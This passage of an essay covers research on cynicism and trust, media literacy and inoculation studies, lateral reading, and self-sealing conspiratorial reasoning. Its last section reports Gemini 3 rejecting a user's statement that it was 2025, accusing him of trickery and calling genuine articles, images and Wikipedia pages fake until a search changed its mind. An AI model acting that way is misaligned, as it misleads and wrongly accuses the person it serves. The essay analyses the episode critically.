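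*Understanding the Relationship between Cynicism and Trust* presents research in which cynicism reduced trust by biasing how people interpreted ambiguous events and behaviour. Strongly trustworthy behaviour reduced this effect, which suggests that many cynics do respond to evidence if it is clear enough.

Cynicism can also create some of the evidence that sustains it. *Trust as a personal resource*, by Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, describes a study that followed nearly 20,000 Americans for four years. Those who held cynical beliefs were more likely to report disrespectful treatment later, and those who reported disrespectful treatment became more cynical afterward.

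### The cynical genius illusion

Many people think cynics are clever. Stavrova and Ehlebracht (2019), in *The cynical genius illusion*, asked 195 Americans to choose between a cynical person and an idealistic one for a series of tasks. On average, participants picked the cynic for 70% of the tasks that called for mental ability, such as solving a maths problem, but for only 6% of the social tasks, such as cheering up a lovesick teenager. Participants who weren't cynical themselves gave much the same answers.

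The cynic's share of the mental tasks fell considerably, to 56%, when the researchers described the second person's views as "positive" instead of "idealistic", which may have sounded naive. It was 62% among German students, who saw how each person had filled in a questionnaire. British participants, who could choose any mixture of the two people, wanted one that was 56% cynical for mental tasks. People's faith in cynics seems to be common but fairly mild.

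To find out whether cynics really do better, Stavrova and Ehlebracht turned to large surveys that included tests of ability.

| Survey | People | Ability measure | Correlation with cynicism |
|---|---|---|---|
| German adults | 9,197 | Combined reasoning, reading, maths, science and computer tests | −.25 |
| German adolescents, followed for 1 to 7 years | 879 | Reasoning test at age 16 to 18 | −.17 |
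| Adults in 30 countries | 192,115 | Literacy test | −.16 on average |

The correlations are negative, so cynics tended to score lower, but the relationship is weak. With a correlation of −.16, the more cynical of two randomly chosen people will have the lower literacy score about 55% of the time. Many cynics therefore outscore more trusting people. The surveys are good evidence against the belief that cynics are generally cleverer, but they don't justify assuming that a particular cynic is stupid.

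The correlations also don't show what causes what. Ability might reduce cynicism by helping people avoid fraud or afford to live in safer places, where others treat them better. Cynicism might limit ability, since people who distrust what others know will learn less from them. Or something else, such as a hard childhood, might cause both. Stavrova and Ehlebracht controlled for income, age, gender and, among the German adults, personality, and the relationship remained, but no survey can control for every other possible cause.

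They regard the result for adolescents as preliminary evidence that ability comes first, because the teenagers took the test up to seven years before the questionnaire. But the analysis didn't include how cynical the teenagers were when they took the test, so the more cynical ones may already have had lower scores.

In countries where courts worked well and corruption was low, people with high scores were clearly less cynical than people with low scores. The gap was smaller in more corrupt countries because high scorers there were more cynical. People with the very lowest scores were about equally cynical everywhere. Stavrova and Ehlebracht infer that able people adopt cynicism when their surroundings justify it, while less able people use it as a safe default. Singapore is one exception to the pattern, with very little corruption but almost no relationship between cynicism and literacy.

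Literacy and maths tests don't measure how well someone spots liars, which is closer to what an assistant has to do. Behavioral Scientist reports that 85% of people would choose a cynic to spot liars, although cynics are worse at it than other people. *Cynical, But Useful?* found that people also expected cynical leaders to be better at detecting misconduct at work. People who are especially afraid of exploitation are less accurate at predicting which strangers will cooperate, because they underestimate how willing strangers are to do so.

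People who are cynical about others may be no less likely to believe what they read. In three experiments with 679 participants, people's general readiness to trust others had no significant relationship with how likely they were to judge statements true.

### Whether cynicism is prudent

Cynicism could be a sensible policy for someone who can't tell honest people from dishonest ones. Cardiff University's *The ambivalence of cynicism* presents the view that, in a world full of pretence, a sensible person is suspicious of official stories from the start. Evolutionary psychologists add that misplaced trust has often harmed people more than misplaced distrust. For example, someone who lends money to a swindler loses all of it, while someone who refuses an honest borrower loses only some interest.

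The strength of this argument depends on how many people are honest, and cynics may be in a poor position to find out. People who trust wrongly often learn of their mistake, sometimes painfully, but those who distrust wrongly usually never learn what would have happened, so they don't correct theirs.

Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning tested this explanation in *Why So Cynical?* (2010). Participants watched 56 short videos of other people and decided whether to trust each one with some money. According to *The Trust Gap*, there were 120 participants and each had €7.50. If they handed it over, the amount grew to €30, and the other person could either keep everything or give half back. Trusting therefore paid off, on average, if more than 50% of people would share. Participants guessed that 52% would, which would have made trusting barely worthwhile. But 80% did, so trusting returned €12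 on average.

The researchers then varied what participants learned. Some never found out what the people in the videos had decided. Others found out only about the people they had trusted, as usually happens in life. A third group found out what everyone had decided. By the end, the third group had raised its estimate to 71% and handed over the money about 70% of the time, while the other two groups remained too pessimistic.

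Fetchenhauer and colleagues later wrote that full feedback made the bias vanish, but 71% is still below 80%, so it is safer to say feedback removed most of it. The missing feedback also can't fully explain the bias. A participant who trusted 28 of the 56 people at random would have seen about 22 of them share the money, which is enough to work out that most people do. Participants may have credited these successes to their own skill at reading faces and assumed that the people they turned away would have cheated them.

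The finding that people underestimate others' trustworthiness has held up well. Fetchenhauer and colleagues report that senior managers of an international bank did so by at least 15% in each of 51 seminars. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, describe two earlier experiments. In one, participants expected 45% of people to return the money, and 79% did. In the other, they expected 59%, and 90% did. But these studies don't test why people make this mistake, and much of the evidence comes from the same group of researchers.

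People's actions can also differ from their stated expectations. In the two earlier experiments, Dunning and colleagues calculated that only 30% of participants should have handed over their money, given their low expectations and the odds they would accept in a gamble, but 64% and 56% did. The researchers think people feel they ought to trust, partly because refusing would insult the other person. They compare this to clients who find it harder to reject a financial adviser's recommendation after the adviser discloses a conflict of interest, because rejecting it would suggest the adviser is dishonest. This may be another reason disclosure protects people less than one would hope. Someone reading a web page alone has nobody to offend, so their cynicism may affect their decisions more than it did in these games.

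The financial cost of cynicism is harder to determine outside the laboratory. *Cynical beliefs about human nature and income* (2016) argues that cynics earn less because they avoid cooperation and spend too much on protecting themselves. In the study's American and German data, cynical people had lower incomes up to nine years later, even after the researchers allowed for earlier income and education. But Fetchenhauer and colleagues cite 2025 work by Brandt and others that found no significant effect of trust on income. They also report that trust brings no income advantage in societies with many murders and little charitable giving. They recommend trusting most people most of the time while watching for signs of dishonesty, though not everywhere.

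The 80% figure comes from strangers in a simple game, most of whom had no practice in deceiving anyone. We shouldn't expect the same honesty from people who sell knee supplements for a living. Feedback is also worse for health claims. Participants who trusted a cheat knew at once that they had lost their money, but someone who buys useless capsules may never find out that they don't work, because knee pain comes and goes by itself. Experience can therefore leave a buyer too trusting as well as too cynical.

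An assistant faces the same problem with every page it dismisses, since it seldom learns whether the page was right. Its developers could check a sample of old claims from one kind of source, including claims the assistant rejected, against later research. This would give it something like the full feedback in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's experiment. If many of the rejected claims turned out to be true, the assistant would be too cynical about that kind of source.

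## Whether teaching people to question sources makes them more accurate

Schools, newspapers and social media companies try to protect people from false claims by teaching them to question what they read. Psychologists usually test such lessons by showing people a mixture of true and false news and asking how much of it they believe. A lesson can reduce belief in the false items by improving people's discrimination (their ability to tell reliable claims from unreliable ones) or by making them more inclined to disbelieve everything.

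### Telling better judgement from more disbelief

Suppose that before a lesson people believe 80% of true items and 40% of false ones, and afterwards they believe 70% and 30%. A researcher who looks only at the false items will report that the lesson cut belief in them by a quarter, and will miss that belief in true items also fell.

Signal detection theory separates the two effects. According to Tom Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation*, it grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, who had to decide whether a blip was a plane or static. Researchers who apply it to news assume that each item seems more or less plausible to a reader, and that the reader believes items above a certain threshold. True items seem more plausible than false ones on average, but the two groups overlap. If the plausibility of each group follows a bell curve, the distance between the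 centres of the curves, in standard deviations, measures discrimination and is called d′ (pronounced "d prime").

A reader who believes 80% of true items has a threshold 0.842 standard deviations below the centre of the true curve. If the reader also believes 40% of false items, the threshold is 0.253 above the centre of the false curve. The centres are therefore 1.095 apart, so d′ is about 1.10. After the lesson both distances are 0.524, so d′ is about 1.05. The reader tells true from false about as well as before, but now needs an item to be more plausible before believing it.

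| | True items believed | False items believed | d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| After the lesson | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| After a lesson that improves discrimination | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |

The last column gives the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two curves, and a negative number means the reader leans towards belief. Researchers call this lean "response bias", which is unrelated to bias in the source.

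Some studies subtract belief in false items from belief in true ones. In the example this gives 40 points both times, which is roughly right, but the method can mislead. A reader who believes 95% of true items and 71% of false ones also has a d′ of about 1.10, but a gap of only 24 points. If that reader becomes stricter and believes 80% and 40%, the gap grows to 40 points without any improvement in discrimination. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, criticise difference scores for mixing changes in strictness with changes in discrimination. Other studies measure only responses to misleading content. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, which pooled 40 studies with 85,373 participants, found that advance warnings about manipulation lowered the credibility of such content by about a third of a standard deviation. Either better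 judgement or general disbelief could produce that result.

Whether extra disbelief does harm depends on how much of what people read is true. If half of the items are true, readers in the example judge 70 of every 100 correctly both before and after the lesson. If 90 of every 100 are true, the lesson lowers that number from 78 to 70, and if only 10 are true, it raises it from 62 to 70. The lesson would therefore help someone who reads mostly adverts for miracle cures and harm someone who reads mostly reputable news.

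### Warnings that lower belief in true news

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, looked for this kind of harm among 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on a mock Facebook page, then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two false ones on a four-point scale. Depending on the group, the posts checked a politician's claim, gave tips on spotting fake or biased news, or reported on misinformation as a problem. A control group saw none of these.

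Fact-checks worked best. In the United States, they lowered ratings of the false statements by more than a third of a point. News coverage of misinformation lowered them by 0.14 or 0.27 of a point, depending on whether it explained that misinformation is less common than people think. But both versions also lowered ratings of the true statements by about 0.13.

The tips on biased news come closest to teaching people about motives, because they were meant to make readers consider the assumptions and motivations behind a story. The researchers expected these tips to reduce belief in true news less than the usual advice on spotting fakes does. But Americans and Poles who read the tips rated true statements 0.10 and 0.16 points lower, respectively, and did not rate false statements significantly lower. The American result is borderline.

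Most of the posts didn't clearly change the difference between people's ratings of true and false statements. Only the American fact-checks widened it, and one kind of news coverage in Poland narrowed it. In Hong Kong, the researchers found no significant effects on belief, and when they questioned the Americans again a week later, every effect had disappeared. Two Facebook posts are therefore unlikely to make anyone cynical. But people see such warnings repeatedly outside the laboratory, and a study of a single exposure can't show whether the effects add up.

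### Games that teach manipulation

In *Bad News*, a free online game that more than a million people have played, players gain followers by spreading misinformation. They use six techniques, such as impersonating someone, stirring up outrage and spreading conspiracy theories. Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, psychologists who helped design the game, compare it to a vaccine, with a weak dose of manipulation building resistance to stronger doses. Psychologists call this approach inoculation. In the first evaluation, published in 2019, players rated fake headlines as less reliable after playing than before.

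Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. Participants in such studies rate headlines on a scale. The researchers measured discrimination as the chance that a player rates a random true headline above a random false one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. Where the true and false headlines were comparable, the games didn't improve discrimination but led players to rate all the headlines as less reliable.

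The 2019 study did show an improvement, but its true headlines had been widely reported, while the researchers had made up the false ones. Players who became more sceptical of every headline would still have believed the ones they already knew to be true, so their judgement would have seemed to improve.

Two further studies found much the same as the reanalysis. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four teams of psychology students each repeated an earlier experiment but included more true tweets. In all four experiments, playing *Bad News* lowered belief in the false tweets and lowered belief in the true ones by as much or nearly as much. Maertens, Götz and colleagues (2024), a group that included Roozenbeek and van der Linden, found in *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* that players got better at detecting fake news but also became more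 distrustful, each by about a third of a standard deviation. Their ability to tell true from false didn't improve significantly.

### The designers' reply

Van der Linden and others answered the criticism with a larger analysis. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that inoculation games and videos both help people tell reliable information from misinformation without making them more sceptical overall.

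This reply moved Stafford back towards thinking that inoculation works, but he still has a doubt because all the data came from the researchers' own group. If their experiments share a flaw, such as false items with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, running more of the same experiments won't correct it. This is a better objection than pointing out that the designers want their game to succeed. Critics want their criticism accepted too, and neither wish affects whether the experiments share a flaw.

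A different meta-analysis contradicts the designers. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. Inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter about what they accepted as true but didn't make them better at telling true from false. Reminders to think about accuracy changed neither. Paying people for correct answers improved their ability to tell true from false without making them stricter, which suggests that some mistakes come from not trying very hard.

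The American Psychological Association suggests in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* that the added scepticism could partly come from the design of these studies. If a test contains mostly false items, participants may notice and sensibly raise their threshold for believing an item. This could explain some of the results for the games, but it explains Hoes and colleagues' findings less well, because their participants rated more true statements than false ones and the control group rated the same statements.

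The most impressive result for *Bad News* came from India, where 1,002 participants were noticeably better at telling true headlines from false ones after playing. However, everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for about half of them. Discrimination, measured by the area under the curve, was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after. Their sample was too small to rule out a slight improvement, and each test had only two true headlines, so a player's opinion of a single headline could make a large difference. An independent trial with many more true headlines would do more to settle the dispute than another reanalysis.

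If the game doesn't improve discrimination, one reason may be that its warning signs also appear in honest reporting. Seabrooke and colleagues cite a study that found highly polarised covid coverage in reputable newspapers, and polarising people is one of the game's six techniques.

Players may also need to find out when they are wrong. Leder, Schellinger, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation for gamified inoculation interventions*, added exercises that told players whether their answers were right. The exercises improved discrimination, but in the experiment that compared the game with and without them, the gain was only 0.06 of a standard deviation. People who have learned to recognise manipulation techniques often do so in a direct test, but the skill may not help them elsewhere. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness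 of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, examined whether people use it while scrolling and found that inoculation had a limited effect.

### Whether asking who benefits feeds distrust

Media literacy teachers often encourage students to ask who paid for a story, who wrote it and why. The technology scholar danah boyd thinks this can backfire. In a 2017 essay, *Has media literacy become self-destructive?*, boyd asked whether Americans had become too distrustful of experts. The fuller argument is in a talk to educators, published as *You think you want media literacy… do you?* (boyd, 2018).

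People who already regard CNN or the *New York Times* as fake news, boyd argues, will use these questions to look for flaws. They will find some, because every news organisation has them, and may conclude that the media is lying or even part of a conspiracy. The question "who benefits?" makes this easy, since honest and dishonest newspapers both profit from readers.

Propagandists can also encourage questioning. The Russian state broadcaster RT used the slogan "Question more", and one of its adverts asked how reliable the evidence for human influence on the climate was. boyd observes that this sounds quite reasonable to anyone who isn't already confident of the answer. In another case, a white teenager looked up the killing of Trayvon Martin, a black teenager, to understand the news coverage. He searched for a phrase he had seen on Wikipedia, found a racist website, and in 2015 murdered nine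 black churchgoers in Charleston. boyd argues that doubt leaves people without an answer, and that others are ready to supply one.

The adverts and the murders show that a search for hidden truths can go badly wrong, but they don't show how often media literacy lessons have that result. The evidence that people question selectively is better. In the meta-analysis *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024), people who thought more analytically were more prone to partisan bias, perhaps because they used their reasoning to defend what they already believed. A lesson in finding motives may similarly give students more reasons to reject sources they dislike.

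Media literacy educators replied that boyd had misdescribed their work. In one of several responses collected by the blog Blogwalker, Faith Rogow says that lessons teach students to "interrogate" what they see, and that inquiry differs from doubt. Renee Hobbs pointed to classes in which students analyse films, make public service announcements and discuss their own choices as an audience. Ioanna Noula (2018), an education researcher at the London School of Economics, objected that boyd never defines critical thinking and treats it as a habit of doubting everything. She agrees that doubt can be toxic when driven by arrogance or strong loyalties, but thinks it is essential when people use it modestly.

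boyd and Noula also disagree about motives. boyd would have students spend less time on the intentions behind a message and more on why people interpret it differently, and on how they themselves fill in gaps when information is sparse. Noula objects that ignoring intentions hides the role of power and self-interest. She has a point, since a student who never asks about funding will miss some of the bias in drug trials. But lessons can have effects that teachers don't intend. Hoes and colleagues meant their tips on bias to encourage nuanced judgement, but the tips lowered belief in true statements.

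Broader evidence on media literacy lessons is mixed. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 49 experiments with 81,155 participants, found that the lessons help. But it counts believing less misinformation as resilience, as well as being better at telling true information from false, so it doesn't directly contradict the meta-analysis that found only stricter judgement.

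### Leaving the page

In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew studied a different way of questioning sources by watching ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate unfamiliar websites. In one task, participants compared the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, with the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away in 2002 because its members opposed adoption by same-sex couples.

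The historians and students mostly read vertically, staying on the site to study it. Official-looking logos, references and web addresses often misled them. The fact-checkers read laterally, taking a quick look and then opening new tabs to search for what others said about the organisation. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, while many historians thought both sites were reliable and most students preferred the College. The fact-checkers were also much faster. The study included only ten fact-checkers, who do this for a living, so it identifies a promising method but doesn't show that anyone can learn it.

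Later trials suggest that students can learn to judge sources better. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, McGrew and three colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 499 pupils in one American school district. Some classes had six lessons on lateral reading as part of a course on government, and their pupils improved more at judging online sources than pupils in matched classes that followed the usual course. However, the researchers didn't assign pupils to classes at random, and the written answers they scored don't show separately how often pupils trusted good and bad sources.

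Folco Panizza and colleagues measured accuracy on both valid and invalid claims in *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* (2022). Their two online experiments had 5,387 participants, some of whom saw a pop-up recommending fact-checkers' techniques. The pop-up made people more likely to use these techniques and improved their accuracy when they didn't know the source. Paying people for correct answers helped in a wider range of cases.

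Lateral reading, which means checking what others say about a source, can work better than guessing at motives because the source controls its own page. Suppose that 90% of reliable health websites look professional, and so do 80% of unreliable ones. A reader who initially gives a site a 50% chance of being reliable should raise that only to 53% on seeing a professional look. Now suppose a regulator or a reputable newspaper has criticised 30% of unreliable sites but only 2% of reliable ones. If the same reader searches for such criticism, finding it should lower the 50% to about 6%, and finding none should raise it to 58%.

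The search can therefore increase trust as well as reduce it, which a search for motives seldom does. A record of withdrawn claims or failed products is also closer to the rate used in the likelihood calculation, which is how often the source says something works when it doesn't.

Looking into a source's record often reveals its interests too. One website in Wineburg and McGrew's study presented research on the minimum wage, and a few searches connected it to a public relations firm that worked for the restaurant industry. Finding that connection gives a reader evidence of an interest, rather than a guess based on disliking the site's tone.

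The method depends on what the search returns. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2024), Kevin Aslett and colleagues asked people to search for information about recent news articles, some of them false. Across five experiments, searching made people more likely to believe the false ones, particularly when the search engine returned low-quality sources. Someone who searches for a new supplement may find ten sites that repeat the maker's press release. Fact-checkers are better at choosing which results to open, and they look first for information about the source, because searching for the claim itself is more likely to lead back to people promoting it. If a new source has no record yet, its interests may be among the few things a reader can find out.

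### Learning to recognise reliable news

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 194,438 participants in 40 countries and found that people already tell true news from false news quite well. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations. They were also slightly better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news, so their mistakes leaned towards doubt, whereas most lessons on questioning sources assume that people believe too much. In slides about the same research, Pfänder (2024) concludes that there is more room to raise acceptance of true news than to lower acceptance of false news.

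These results come from studies that asked people to judge the news, and people may be less careful when nobody asks them to. The studies also used false items that fact-checkers had already identified, and these may be easier to recognise than a misleading summary of a real trial. For example, a reader who easily spots an invented massacre could still miss that a supplement maker chose the painkiller dose to make its own product look good.

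In *Media literacy tips promoting reliable news improve discernment and enhance trust in traditional media* (2024), Sacha Altay, Andrea De Angelis and Emma Hoes gave 3,919 Americans tips on spotting false news, tips on recognising reliable news, or a mixture. The first kind mainly lowered belief in false news, the second mainly raised belief in true news, and the mixture did both. All three improved people's ability to tell true news from false by similar amounts, so warnings don't always cause general disbelief. The mixture worked best when three-quarters of the items were true, the most realistic proportion tested.

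Seabrooke and colleagues think practice may teach people to tell true claims from false ones better than explicit rules do. They describe a study in which people judged headlines better than chance, even though they said they were mostly guessing or using intuition. This suggests that they had picked up patterns they couldn't put into words. Training could build on this by showing people many true and false examples and telling them which is which. Developers who tell a language model to be more critical of sources face the same problem as people who teach this skill, and they need to test the model on claims that deserve belief as well as claims that don't.

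## When attributing motives becomes conspiratorial reasoning

Some readers who keep asking who benefits come to believe that their sources are working together to deceive them, and sometimes they are right. In December 1953, the heads of several large American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response to research linking smoking with lung cancer. Weeks later, they ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to support research into the question. One company, Brown & Williamson, described the strategy in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product." In 2006, a federal judge ruled that the companies had broken racketeering law by conspiring to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking.

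A smoker who said in 1960 that cigarette companies were secretly coordinating to play down the danger of smoking would have sounded paranoid to many people. The claim was true, and an assistant that rejected every claim about a secret plot would have wrongly rejected it.

### Judging theories singly or as a class

In *The Philosophy of Conspiracy Theories* (2014), the philosopher M R. X. Dentith defines a conspiracy theory as any explanation of an event that cites a conspiracy as an important cause. By this definition, the standard account of the 11 September attacks is a conspiracy theory, because nineteen hijackers and their backers plotted in secret. Dentith concludes that we learn little about a theory from the fact that it is a conspiracy theory, and that we have to judge each one on its evidence, a view philosophers call particularism. One argument for particularism is that real conspirators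 would benefit if people routinely dismissed conspiracy theories without examining them.

Quassim Cassam, in *Conspiracy Theories* (2019), capitalizes the term to refer to a narrower class of theories. His Conspiracy Theories are speculative, amateurish and contrary to the official or obvious account, and he thinks their main function is to spread political propaganda, whatever the people who repeat them intend. The class includes the theory that the American government destroyed the Twin Towers, but not the journalists' account of Watergate. Cassam thinks these theories are very unlikely to be true and that we therefore needn't approach each new one with an open mind.

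In an earlier essay, Cassam imagined Oliver, who has spent years studying the 9/11 attacks and believes that government agents planted explosives in the towers. Cassam attributes this belief to Oliver's intellectual character, calling him gullible and careless. C. S. Lewis complained about a similar habit, explaining why someone is wrong before showing that he is, but in this case engineers had already examined why the towers fell. If they hadn't, Oliver's character would be a poor reason for rejecting his theory.

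Part of the dispute is about words, because Dentith's definition of a conspiracy theory includes Watergate and Cassam's excludes it. Their substantive disagreement is about how to judge a theory that someone has just encountered. Cassam's labels help less there than they seem to, since a reader has to look at the evidence to learn that a theory is speculative. But a reader can still take a starting probability from the kind of theory it is. If only 2% of theories of some kind are true, and a leaked memo appears that is fifty times as likely if this theory is true as if it is false, the probability rises to about 50%. An assistant can therefore start out very doubtful, as Cassam recommends, and still revise its view when evidence appears, which is most of what Dentith wants.

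In *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999), Brian Keeley gives a reason to distrust conspiracy theories that go on for years without good evidence. Their supporters have to explain why investigators haven't confirmed them, and usually do so by adding the investigators to the plot. Keeley argues that some theories end up requiring distrust of so many people and institutions that a believer has hardly any grounds left for believing anything.

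Suppose a devoted user of the knee capsules reads the regulator's notice and decides that painkiller companies bribed the regulator. When a university trial then finds no benefit, the user decides that the companies also bribed the university, the journal that published the trial, and the arthritis charity that reported it. Each added bribe lets the theory explain contrary evidence but makes the theory less probable. If the user gives the first bribe a 10% chance, and the second a 10% chance assuming the first happened, the probability of both is 1%.

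The theory about tobacco never had this problem, because it required distrust only of the companies, their publicists and the scientists they paid, all of whom had an obvious interest. Most of the evidence against cigarettes came from doctors, statisticians and public health authorities, whom people could still trust while believing the theory. Keeley's argument is weaker in a country where one party controls the courts, newspapers and universities, because a single plot there can corrupt all of them.

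### Why self-sealing reasoning is incoherent

The capsule user who takes the university's trial as proof of a wider plot is using self-sealing reasoning, treating evidence against a suspicion as support for it. This is worse than stubbornness because it breaks the rules of probability, whatever the truth about the regulator.

Suppose the user thinks there is a 20% chance that officials are covering up the capsules' benefits, and an auditor is looking into it. If the auditor publishes a report alleging a cover-up, the user will call it proof. If no such report appears, the user will say that someone suppressed it and that this shows how powerful the conspirators are.

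Let C be the claim that there is a cover-up and R the appearance of the report. A cover-up must come either with a report or without one, so

P(C) = P(R) × P(C given R) + P(not R) × P(C given not R)

The user's current belief is an average of what the user would believe after each outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is. An average can't be smaller than both of the numbers in it. So if the report would raise the probability of a cover-up, its absence has to lower it, as long as both outcomes are possible.

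If the auditor's report has a 30% chance of appearing and would raise the user's belief in a cover-up from 0.20 to 0.40, silence must lower that belief to about 0.11. A user who plans to raise it to 0.40 after a report and 0.30 after silence has an expected belief of 0.33, and should therefore already be at 0.33 before the auditor acts.

Likelihood ratios give the same result. In the example, the report would appear 60% of the time if there were a cover-up and 22.5% of the time if there weren't. We would then see silence 40% of the time with a cover-up and 77.5% of the time without one, so silence favours innocence by nearly two to one.

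A believer can reply that conspirators hide evidence. Keeley grants that failing to find evidence counts for less when somebody is trying to hide it. If the conspirators suppress reports so well that one is no more likely to appear with a cover-up than without, the absence of reports isn't evidence either way, and the user can keep the probability at 0.20. But the user can't raise it, because the absence of reports could raise the probability only if a report alleging a cover-up would lower it, and no believer thinks that.

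Particular denials can be suspicious. If the auditor publishes a report clearing the officials and withdraws it the next day without explanation, that may well raise the probability of a cover-up, provided an ordinary clearing report would have lowered it. The rule applies to the average over all possible outcomes.

People can treat any outcome as support for a suspicion without noticing, because they only ever see one outcome. When a report doesn't appear, for example, they think of an explanation and don't ask what they would have said if it had appeared. An assistant can guard against this by working out, before it searches, which results would make a suspicion less likely. If it can't think of any, there is no point in counting what it finds as support.

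### The traits of conspiratorial thinking

The psychologists Stephan Lewandowsky and John Cook listed seven habits of conspiratorial thinking in *The Conspiracy Theory Handbook* (2020), a guide for teachers and fact-checkers. The initials of the seven habits spell CONSPIR.

| Trait | Meaning | How the capsule user might show it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | Accepting ideas that can't both be true | The regulator never read the trial, and it buried the trial because the results were so good |
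| Overriding suspicion | Extreme distrust of the official account | Nothing the regulator publishes about any product is true |
| Nefarious intent | Assuming that the plotters' motives are always evil | The officials want people to stay in pain |
| Something must be wrong | Distrusting the official account whatever the specific evidence | That complaint was mistaken, but they are still hiding something |
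| Persecuted victim | Seeing oneself as both victim and hero | The few who speak up for the capsules are risking everything |
| Immune to evidence | Treating counterevidence as part of the plot | The new trial shows how far the bribery goes |
| Re-interpreting randomness | Reading chance events as deliberate | The maker's website crashed that week, so someone attacked it |

Unlike ordinary cynicism, overriding suspicion is aimed at one side. The user who rejects every word from the regulator may trust an anonymous blog completely. Assuming nefarious intent goes further than the mistake Hanlon's razor warns against, because it rules out carelessness, bureaucratic caution and honest error from the start. The two habits support each other, because suspicion leads the user to reject the official explanation for the notice, and nefarious intent gives them another that would fit any notice the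 regulator could have written.

These traits also tend to appear together in practice. In *CONSPIRED*, Bates, Glockner and colleagues (2025) labelled the traits in 1,974 excerpts from articles on conspiracy websites. They merged "something must be wrong" with overriding suspicion because readers could rarely tell the two apart. Overriding suspicion and nefarious intent were the most common traits, and they appeared together in 428 excerpts.

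The list describes how someone argues, so it can't be used to judge whether the person is right. Bates and colleagues note that some conspiracy theories proved accurate, including those about Watergate and mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Someone who accused the tobacco companies of evil motives in 1960 would have shown at least one trait on the list. Immunity to evidence is the most useful warning sign of the seven, because it is a fault in the reasoning even when the conclusion is true.

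Psychologists use the term conspiracy mentality for a general readiness to believe in plots. In *Using Power as a Negative Cue* (2018), Roland Imhoff, Pia Lamberty and Olivier Klein report a survey and three experiments on how it affects trust in sources of historical knowledge. People usually find a source more credible when it has standing and authority. As conspiracy mentality rose, participants found powerful sources less credible and powerless ones more credible.

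Power affects the likelihood calculation because a ministry can hide things that a blogger can't. But a ministry also has more access to the facts and more people watching it for mistakes. Treating power as a bad sign in itself rewards anyone who can pose as a lone outsider, which a company selling knee capsules can do quite easily. It also makes a source lose trust for acquiring the staff, records and legal authority that would let it find out the truth.

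### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Google's Gemini 3 made a similar mistake about the date in November 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had early access to it. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* includes his account. When he told the model that it was 2025, it rejected this and accused him of trying to trick it. He showed it articles and images from that year, and it replied that he had made them with generative AI. It listed "dead giveaways" that real Wikipedia entries were fake, and claimed that small details in Google image search thumbnails showed they were fake too.

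Karpathy then realised that he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and conceded that he was right. It also apologised, according to dig.watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. The model's training data ran only through 2024. Karpathy suspects that he had an early version with an out-of-date system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), which may be another reason it treated the year as 2024.

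Some doubt was reasonable at the start, because people do try to fool chatbots, convincing fake articles are easy to make, and the model couldn't check for itself. Its confidence about the year was less reasonable. People start using a model only after its training has ended, and they keep using it for a long time. The model would have no record of 2025 whether the conversation took place in late 2024 or a year later, so the lack of a record wasn't evidence for either date. A reader's comment on a later post compares the right attitude to that of someone who has spent many months in a cave and expects the news to be surprising.

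The model could also fairly have discounted the later exhibits, since they all came from the same person. Suppose it began with a 10% probability that the year was 2025, and thought Karpathy would produce matching articles 90% of the time if that was true and forge them 30% of the time if it was false. The articles should then raise the probability to 25%. Someone who has forged one batch will probably forge another, so a second batch might be 90% likely if he was honest and 80% likely if he wasn't, which raises the probability only to about 27%. With these invented figures, the model could have stayed doubtful for quite a while, but each exhibit should have moved it a little towards 2025.

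Counterevidence could no longer change the model's belief once it began to treat the material it was shown as proof of the trick. Calling an article fake because it describes 2025 assumes the conclusion. Looking for signs of forgery would have been a better test if real pages could pass it, but the model found such signs in genuine Wikipedia entries. If it finds them in 90% of real pages and 95% of fake ones, finding them is almost no evidence that a page is fake. The model could have discovered this by applying the same scrutiny to a page it already knew to be real.

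Searching worked because it gave the model evidence that Karpathy hadn't supplied. If the model had dismissed the search results as forged too, nothing could have corrected its belief. In this conversation, it rejected Karpathy's evidence but accepted an independent source. It could also have avoided the dispute by replying that its information stopped in 2024 and it couldn't confirm the date, which would have required no claim about Karpathy's motives.

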